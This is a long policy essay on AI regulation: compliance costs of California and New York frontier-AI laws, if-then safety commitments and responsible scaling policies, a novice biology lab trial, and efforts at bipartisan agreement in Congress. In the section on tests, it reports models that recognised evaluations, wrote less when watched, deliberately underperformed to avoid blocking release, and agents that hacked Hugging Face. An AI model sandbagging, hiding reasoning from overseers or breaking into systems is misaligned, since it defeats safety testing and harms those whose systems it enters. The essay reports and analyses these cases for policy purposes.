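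Closing the other plants couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened, but it lowered the chance of another. The shutdown's harm should therefore be compared with the deaths it could prevent in future accidents, not with the deaths from the past one. The abstract of the economists' revised paper leaves out the comparison with the past accident. Their estimate also covers only the effect of higher prices. Counting deaths from the extra air pollution would make the shutdown look worse.

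Another study, *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023), suggests that incentives other than price explained most of the fall in electricity use. It found that the government's electricity-saving campaigns increased deaths, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. According to Context, a news site, the study estimated about 7,710 extra deaths a year, mostly among people over 65.

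Both studies could be right, since one is about cold weather and the other mostly about heat, but adding their totals might count some deaths twice. If the campaigns caused most of the harm, the government could have kept the plants closed and still prevented many deaths by telling older people to leave the air conditioning on.

### How the same errors affect AI safeguards

The engineering model failed in Michigan because people trusted a forecast that nobody had checked against enough real bills. Forecasts of how many hours it will take to comply with an AI law, or how many customers a filter will annoy, also deserve suspicion. A pilot with a few companies would give better figures if someone other than the companies or the regulator checked them.

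These calculations often leave out people's time. In Michigan, the work was free to households, yet the economists spent about $1,050 on outreach for each home that received it. Some families may have expected little benefit, but forms, inspections and waiting probably deterred others. Likewise, an advocate who asks hospitals to report AI incidents should count the half hour a nurse spends on a report as well as the cost of the reporting website.

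Analysts can also overcount benefits. Part of what the Michigan families saved on their bills came from other energy customers, so it was not a gain to society. With AI safeguards, the usual mistake is to credit several measures with preventing the same harm. Suppose that break-ins cost a company $10 million a year, and that audits and better isolation of its systems would each prevent 60 per cent of the losses if adopted alone. Each costs $4 million a year and saves $6 million, so each is a no-regret measure. But once the company has audits, only $4 million of losses remain, and isolation would prevent just $2.4 million of that. Adding isolation would therefore lose the company $1.6 million a year. Because a measure that is no-regret on its own may not be worth adding to others, analysts need to recalculate the benefit of each measure with the others in place.

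### Whether reporting rules burden companies

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock of LawAI claim that their programme of reporting and building up government capacity would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. They compare complying with an abandoned federal rule to sending an email every few months. Under that rule, companies would have reported the results of safety tests and described how they protected their models. A company would have had to gather that material, have lawyers check it and send it securely, which is more work than writing an email. The comparison is still reasonable for a company that already runs the tests and keeps the records. Winter and Bullock say that none of the companies affected objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often.

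State laws place their heaviest duties on very large companies. California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) applies them to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses almost the same threshold. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and exempts companies that only use or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a developer can meet this requirement with the system card (a description of a model and its tests) that it may publish anyway.

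Only a weak estimate of the staff time is available for New York. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unsigned and unverified document that a user posted on claude.ai, suggests 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. It appears to describe the law before the 2026 amendments. At an assumed $300 an hour, the highest figure comes to $840,000, less than 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million. If the estimate were ten times too low, the cost would still be under 2 per cent, so the burden would still be negligible, at least for companies of that size.

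Official estimates mostly cover what a law will cost the state, because that is what legislatures want to know. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 describes the cost of enforcing its whistleblower rules as "unknown but potentially significant". Companies can end up paying some of the state's costs. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected that a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies, proposed in a ballot measure, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover this. If five companies split a bill of $50 million equally, each would pay $10 million a year, about 12 times the staff cost calculated for New York. Winter and Bullock say taxpayers would bear the costs of their approach, but that depends on how the government pays for its new capacity. The Legislative Analyst's Office also thought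 companies might change their research or investment plans in response to the ballot measure, and called the effect uncertain.

Differences between state rules add to the work. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A company that operates in both states has to be ready for the shorter deadline, and its engineers may have to write the first report while they are still trying to fix the problem.

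The European Union asks for more than either state. Under its Code of Practice, a company has to write a detailed safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it. Winter and Bullock add that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with a full set of obligations. A fair estimate of compliance costs in Europe would have to include the reports and the legal advice about when to write them.

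Winter and Bullock accept that audits cost more than reports, but they call the burden "fairly minimal" if the rules are well designed, without giving a figure. They mention that some leading AI companies have asked for audits, but a large company may welcome a cost that its smaller rivals would find harder to bear.

The most serious doubt about the claim is that the rules may grow. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee amended SB 53 so that it would have required annual outside audits from 2030. New York's law creates an office with the power to write further rules, as Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislatures may also lower the threshold at which rules apply. A California Assembly committee called the requirements of SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that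 cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Months after the legislature passed that bill, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. To keep covering the most capable models, a legislature would have had to lower the threshold, and the rules would then have applied to much smaller companies.

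The original RAISE Act showed how this could happen. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) criticised it for covering models trained on a larger model's outputs if the computing cost more than $5 million. That rule would have included well-funded start-ups far from the frontier. The $840,000 would be negligible for a giant company but 8.4 per cent of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million. Burgher Gray also feared that foreign competitors would escape the law in practice while American companies paid for it.

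Winter and Bullock want a regulatory agency to define which models count as frontier models, because it can update the definition faster than a legislature. This is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the future cost harder to predict. A legislature could let the agency update the technical threshold but keep the $500 million revenue threshold in the statute. Start-ups would then be exempt from the heaviest duties unless legislators voted to extend them, though this would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

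## Tying costly safeguards to evidence

Some safeguards are too costly to adopt unless the danger is real. A sceptic won't adopt them now, and someone who fears a catastrophe doesn't want to wait until one has begun. The two may still agree on an if-then commitment, a promise to adopt a stated safeguard if a stated sign of danger appears.

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea to a general audience after helping to develop it the year before. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) In his main example, an AI model becomes able to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would then have to ensure that users couldn't get this help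 from the model and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal its weights. Until it could do both, the developer would not release or even store the model.

### The four parts of a commitment

The trigger is the sign that brings the commitment into force. Karnofsky's trigger is an AI's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. This detail is useful because people who disagree about AI would probably never agree that a vaguer trigger, such as "dangerous AI", had been reached.

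Developers need to test whether a model has reached the trigger. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so the closest substitute is to have novices attempt, with the model's help, harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps. Such trials are slow and expensive, and in 2024 most developers relied on simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of work, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may or may not be. Testers also have to work hard to get the model's best performance, or they may miss an ability that a determined user would find.

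The safeguard has to be specific enough for an outsider to check. Karnofsky suggests that a team of skilled attackers should try to get past the protections and approve them only if the attempt fails.

Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has been reached and whether the safeguard is good enough. At OpenAI, internal safety leaders make a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Karnofsky hoped that outside auditors, and later regulators, would take over some of this work, because he didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits.

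### Why a sceptic can sign

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $40 million but takes effect only if AI reaches a specified level of capability. A sceptic who sees a 5 per cent chance of that expects to pay $2 million. Someone who puts the chance at 60 per cent expects to pay $24 million and thinks the protection is well worth it. Adopting the safeguard now would cost $40 million for certain. By accepting the conditional version, the sceptic agrees to pay only if AI turns out to be more capable than they expect.

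This assumes a perfect test. If the test also gives a false alarm in 30 per cent of the cases where AI has not reached the trigger, the sceptic's expected cost is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 40, or $13.4 million. The next table shows the expected cost in millions of dollars at different false-alarm rates, assuming that the test never misses a real danger.

| False alarms among harmless cases | Expected cost if the trigger has a 5% chance | Expected cost if the trigger has a 60% chance |
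|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 24 |
| 10% | 5.8 | 25.6 |
| 30% | 13.4 | 28.8 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 |

At a false alarm rate of 30 per cent, the sceptic expects to pay nearly seven times as much as with a perfect test, while the worried person expects to pay only a fifth more. A sceptic willing to risk $5 million would need a false alarm rate below about 8 per cent. The two may therefore agree on the trigger and the safeguard but disagree about whether the test is accurate enough.

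Missed dangers have the opposite effect. If the test misses half of the dangerous cases, the sceptic hardly cares, but the worried person sees a 30 per cent chance of a dangerous system with no safeguard.

The calculation also depends on what the sceptic doubts. Someone who expects AI to stay weak will think it unlikely to reach a trigger based on ability. Someone like Narayanan or Kapoor, who doubts that ability turns quickly into harm, may think AI is quite likely to reach that trigger but that little harm will follow, so the costly safeguards would be wasted. For that person, the trigger has to be closer to the harm. Evidence that novices do much better in a real laboratory with AI's help would be more persuasive than an AI's high score on a biology exam.

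### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted some safeguards as soon as they could no longer rule out that a model needed them. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe. If a developer waited for proof that a model had reached the trigger, its customers might be using a dangerous model while the tests continued. Anthropic wrote a version of the stricter standard into its policy in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that each model was far enough from the trigger.

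Anthropic first applied its stricter protections, known as ASL-3, on this basis in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these protections are required for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers thought it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the protections, but adopted them anyway. They included filters against help with biological weapons, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who found ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights. The company reserved the right to drop them if further testing showed they were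 unnecessary. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older, looser standard.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a web browser and other software. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as "High" in biology, the level at which its policy required safeguards before release.

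On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with software tools. On 1 September it classed the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, as Critical, and it began a limited release two days later.

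OpenAI's policy required safeguards during the development of a Critical model as well as before its release, and the company had applied them without waiting for the final rating. That policy was only one of its reasons. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its new precautions, including a two-week pause in some training, both to Astra and to the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a different model.

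The Astra case was probably settled faster because hacking is easier to test than biology. Testers can check on a computer whether a model has broken into a system, but they need a laboratory and several weeks to learn whether it helps a person grow cells.

"Cannot rule out" is also a vague standard. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely, so a developer has to decide how much doubt justifies a safeguard. The break-even calculation can help. If a safeguard costs $40 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm from a dangerous model, a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous justifies it. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, the chance would have to be 50 per cent. Acting on suspicion is therefore reasonable for cheap safeguards that a company can later remove, as ASL-3 roughly was, but much harder to defend for a long halt in development.

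### A laboratory trial with novices

The precautions of 2025 depended largely on tests of what models knew. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helped people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

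Each participant worked alone for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were harmless, but together they modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no scientific instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

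The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and they did so about six days sooner. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

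The researchers pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned beforehand and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 100 out of 1,000 novices could do such a task with the internet alone, about 142 could do it with AI, but the true number might be anywhere from 74 to 262.

The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

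This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, and it supports sceptics who think exam scores exaggerate the danger. It is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, and because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. A determined group with some expertise might get more out of the same models, and later models may be more useful to everyone. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the tasks into one project, none of which the trial required.

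The trial tested Claude Opus 4, so it bears directly on Anthropic's decision. The results make it less likely that the model had reached the ASL-3 trigger, though Anthropic had never claimed that it had. A sceptic could reasonably count the decision as a probable false alarm. But Anthropic decided a month before the trial began and nine months before the results came out, so it could not have relied on them. The results also don't show whether the filters worked, because the participants used models without them.

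### When tests stop giving answers

By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. When it announced a new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing quick tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Hong and colleagues had the same problem, since their participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five days.

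The difficulty also arises outside biology. The same month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

If a developer must apply a safeguard to every model it can't clear, and its tests can no longer clear any, every harmless model sets off a false alarm. The sceptic then pays the full $40 million, as in the last row of the table. The if-then commitment has become an ordinary precaution, which the sceptic never agreed to.

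One possible fix is to require only a $4 million part of the safeguard, such as extra monitoring, after an unclear result, and to make the rest depend on a slower, better test. Even if the quick test clears no models, the sceptic's expected cost is then 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 4, or $5.8 million. This works only if the slower test finishes in time and can eventually clear harmless models. Until it finishes, a dangerous model would have only partial protection.

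Models that recognise tests create a different problem. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, reports that Astra could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it. When the researchers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less. According to the same account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Researchers have also caught other models that deliberately did badly on tests after working out that a high score might prevent their release.

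A model that recognises a test can hide an ability, but it can't demonstrate one it lacks. If it breaks into a well-defended system during a test, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. When a model can recognise tests, its failure to show a dangerous ability is therefore less reassuring, and its good behaviour is much less reassuring. This leads testers to miss dangers, the kind of error that someone worried about AI cares about most.

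The trigger for safeguards can also be set in the wrong place. OpenAI's policy required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the company had not rated any model Critical by July 2026, when its agents, running on an unreleased model, hacked Hugging Face. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was revising the policy. OpenAI said it wanted the policy to cover training as well as release and to require stronger evidence that its models behave as intended.

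### Promises that developers can change

A more basic weakness of voluntary commitments is that the company making them can change them. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that general pledge in February 2026.

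Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents this as a response to a collective problem. The overall danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its more practical reasons were that unclear tests had weakened its public case for action, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety regulation, and some of the protections it might need later were beyond any single company. It cited a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

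Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which it had found feasible at reasonable cost. It also kept a narrower promise to delay, which covers two cases. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such a case, it will delay if necessary to match their protections. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances.

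In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI company's safety promises as worthless. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but every other developer can make it too, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The remaining promise may rarely apply, because several companies are close to the frontier and clear evidence about a rival's unreleased models is hard to get. Someone who stopped demanding immediate safeguards in return for the original pledge has reason to feel cheated.

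OpenAI had written its exception into its policy ten months earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess whether it would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", and described the clause as a response to changes in the field. The reasoning seems to be that once a rival has made a dangerous ability available, OpenAI would prevent less harm by withholding it and would still lose customers.

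Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause's conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and a company losing customers to a rival is not the best judge of whether its safeguards have become unnecessary. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complains more broadly that the policy mostly doesn't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so it doesn't commit the company to much.

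An exception that a company publishes in advance is better than one it adds later, because the other side can take it into account before agreeing. Karnofsky recommended such escape clauses in 2024, at least for early voluntary commitments. Someone who sees a 50% chance that a rival will trigger the clause should value the promise little more than half as much as an unconditional one.

A law that bound all the leading developers would remove much of the reason for the exception, at least within one country. Anthropic accepts in its policy that third parties would probably be best at deciding which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Sceptics could benefit too, because an outside body could overrule a company that kept an expensive safeguard after better tests had shown it was unnecessary. But they would have to trust that body not to treat every unclear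 result as a sign of danger.

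## Reaching agreement between people with different reasons

A law that binds every developer needs votes from people who disagree about what AI might do. They can pass it without settling the disagreement, as long as each has some reason to want it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do, but for different reasons. He developed the idea in the 1990s, largely to explain how judges with incompatible theories of law can still agree on who should win a case.

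Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using such agreements in AI policy between scholars who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and scholars who worry about more advanced AI in the longer term. They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, one scholar may fear that criminals will misuse published research, and another may fear the open development of very powerful systems. Both can support a norm that researchers consider misuse before they publish.

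Each party has to back the measure for its own reasons, without demanding that the other side admit it was wrong. This can be hard, because someone who expects human extinction has to accept a text that never mentions it, and a sceptic has to support the same measure as people whose warnings they think do harm.

Stix and Maas argue that agreement brings influence because policymakers treat a divided field as a set of rival interest groups. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 left a caricature of the field, with the campaign by scientists against missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, which kept to concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for a 1972 arms control treaty. The examples are suggestive, but the treaty between the superpowers also had other causes.

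The two groups that Stix and Maas discuss both already wanted AI policy, whereas a sceptic may see nothing urgent to do. Stix and Maas admit that their proposal assumes an urgency that others might contest. A sceptic can accept a no-regret measure without sharing that urgency, as long as they see an ordinary problem worth fixing.

The agreement can also hide a dispute that returns later. Suppose two people support a rule that companies must report AI incidents, one because early warning would let governments halt training, and the other because engineers could learn from each other's mistakes. If they never discussed what the reports were for, one will call for a halt and the other for a software patch when the first alarming report arrives. Stix and Maas call such agreements potentially brittle for this reason, and warn that signing one too early can cut short a conversation that would have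 led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst result is agreement on a principle such as responsible AI development, which is too vague to produce any action but discourages people from arguing about what it means.

### The joint essay of November 2025

Two groups with opposite forecasts have tried to find common ground in public. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* came out the same month. In July, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a think tank in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a summary of what they had in common, and the others revised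 it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The essay has eleven points, five of them mostly forecasts and six about policy. The forecasts depend on the idea of "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The two groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that the world would be far from normal if it arrived within a decade. They disagree about when it will come. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

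On policy, both sides agree that the law should require developers of the most advanced systems to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should evaluate those systems during training as well as at the end. They want stronger whistleblower protection, legal protection for outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI without the public knowing, would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for one. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will produce such an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to prevent it, but they still want the information published because oversight depends on it.

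Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended several of these policies, so they conceded little by signing. It is more surprising that the signatories behind *AI 2027* endorsed the claim that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. None of the signatories had to pay for the measures or face voters, and they gave no costs and named no agency. They also left out licensing, limits on open-weight models and a pause, which divide people most.

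The footnotes show some of the remaining disagreement. The ban on AI control of critical systems applies to current AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027* think it may make sense to hand over important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that a system is safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on controlling AI and deciding how to use it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also think that methods of control other than alignment will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they would be frightened by a company that had excellent controls but had not solved alignment, even though Narayanan and Kapoor would be satisfied with it.

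One forecast the writers shared, that AI would not operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, already looks weaker. In September 2026 Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that agents could complete tasks that would take human experts days (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). This doesn't refute the forecast, because an agent may finish such a task quickly. Even if the forecast was wrong, the case for audits and disclosure still holds, and Painter himself asked the senators for more disclosure.

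### Three attempts in politics

Kokotajlo had tried something similar a year before the joint essay. He had supported SB 1047, California's first bill on the most advanced models, and Dean Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, had opposed it. In October 2024 the two published a joint proposal in *TIME*. They wanted AI companies to tell the public when a model in development reached a major new capability, to publish the goals they train models to follow, to explain why they think their models are safe, and to protect whistleblowers. To agree, they set aside the questions of who should be liable for harm and whether the state should be able to stop a release. The proposal was not binding. Parts of it resemble the law California passed the following year, but that doesn't show that legislators drew on the proposal.

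California's negotiation took longer and produced a law. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors every year. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties to win support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Newsom objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment.

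Wiener rebuilt a new bill, SB 53, around much of that report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It dropped the general duty to prevent harm, the shutdown requirement and, by the final version, the audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Wiener gave up more, but Newsom also moved, from vetoing the earlier bill to signing this one. The experts probably made agreement easier by giving both men a text that neither had written. Low compliance costs for the largest companies also helped.

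The dispute has already returned, because Wiener won a seat in the US House in November 2026 and is asking Congress for much of what he gave up in California. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them, among his proposals.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a meeting on 29 September 2026 between President Trump, who had resisted regulation, and the heads of leading technology companies, some of whom had asked for slower development. Trump signed it, as did Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, to have an internal team check that the monitoring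 works, to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test. At the Senate hearing, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal said that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, because the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. That might work against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the signatories chose.

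In California, the parties agreed by removing requirements, including audits. In Washington, the parties there kept audits but made them voluntary. But the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time", which gives both sides a text to start from.

### Why agreement has produced little federal law

In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. They argue that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper, describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees a threat to human existence, and argues that their quarrel obscures the question of which choices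 humanity must keep open. This plausibly explains why the debate stalls, since people who argue about whether to speed up or stop have little reason to discuss anything in between. But the RAND framework helps more with starting a negotiation than with finishing one, because both camps could accept "meaningful" control and still disagree about every bill.

American politicians and executives already agree on much about AI regulation, and the arguments that delay legislation are often about who should have power. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release and a single body to set standards. They disagreed about how much power the government should have, and Anthropic's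 Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release.

Whether federal law should override state AI laws is another such disagreement. A bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would have overridden them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). At a December panel, a Republican state legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate all wanted more oversight of AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The industry representative wanted one national standard, because conflicting rules are especially expensive for small firms. The legislator, Doug Fiefia of Utah, thought states should keep control of matters such as fraud and deepfakes, and objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Neither position depends on how likely a catastrophe is, so a better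 argument about the danger would not settle the disagreement.

A bill on data centres shows how near-unanimous support can collapse. The House voted 417 to 3 for the bill, which was meant to protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with electricity but only required state regulators to consider the protections. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that nearly all Senate Democrats voted against it because they wanted the protections to be mandatory. The vote was 57 to 43, short of the 60 votes normally needed to get past a filibuster, the Senate's means of delaying a vote indefinitely. The coming election also made agreement harder, as Democrats dismissed the bill as a campaign message and Republicans argued that the vote would put Democrats on the record.

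Senators often can't leave out colleagues who disagree, as experts writing an essay together can leave out anyone who won't sign. They can avoid the 60-vote hurdle by unanimous consent, but then any one senator can stop a bill. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) describes how a Republican objection blocked a safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner. Two days earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election.

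### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and, on that count, 31 Republicans in the House.

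Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who wants AI development to slow down, thinks AI rules could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be very hard without weakening them. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes the threat of a veto as protection against heavy-handed regulation. Both therefore expect narrow measures to have the best chance of passing, though Wiblin thinks such measures are far from enough.

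The table lists measures that appear to have support in both parties. The evidence is mostly sponsorship and commentators' impressions, which are weaker than recorded votes.

| Measure | Sign of support in both parties | What could divide supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales to China | The leaders of both parties in the House back adding them to the annual defence bill | How strict the limits should be |
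| Protection of model weights from theft | Wiblin writes that nobody in Congress likes the present situation | Whether companies must fix their security before they train stronger models |
| Incident reporting and audits | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has sponsors from both parties | Whether it should override state laws |
| Whistleblower protection | Wiblin sees signs of a large majority | Which disclosures to protect |
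| Ability to shut AI systems down | Crowell & Moring see support emerging in both parties | Who may order a shutdown |
| Liability for harm done by AI agents | Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy sponsor a bill | How careless a company must be before it pays |

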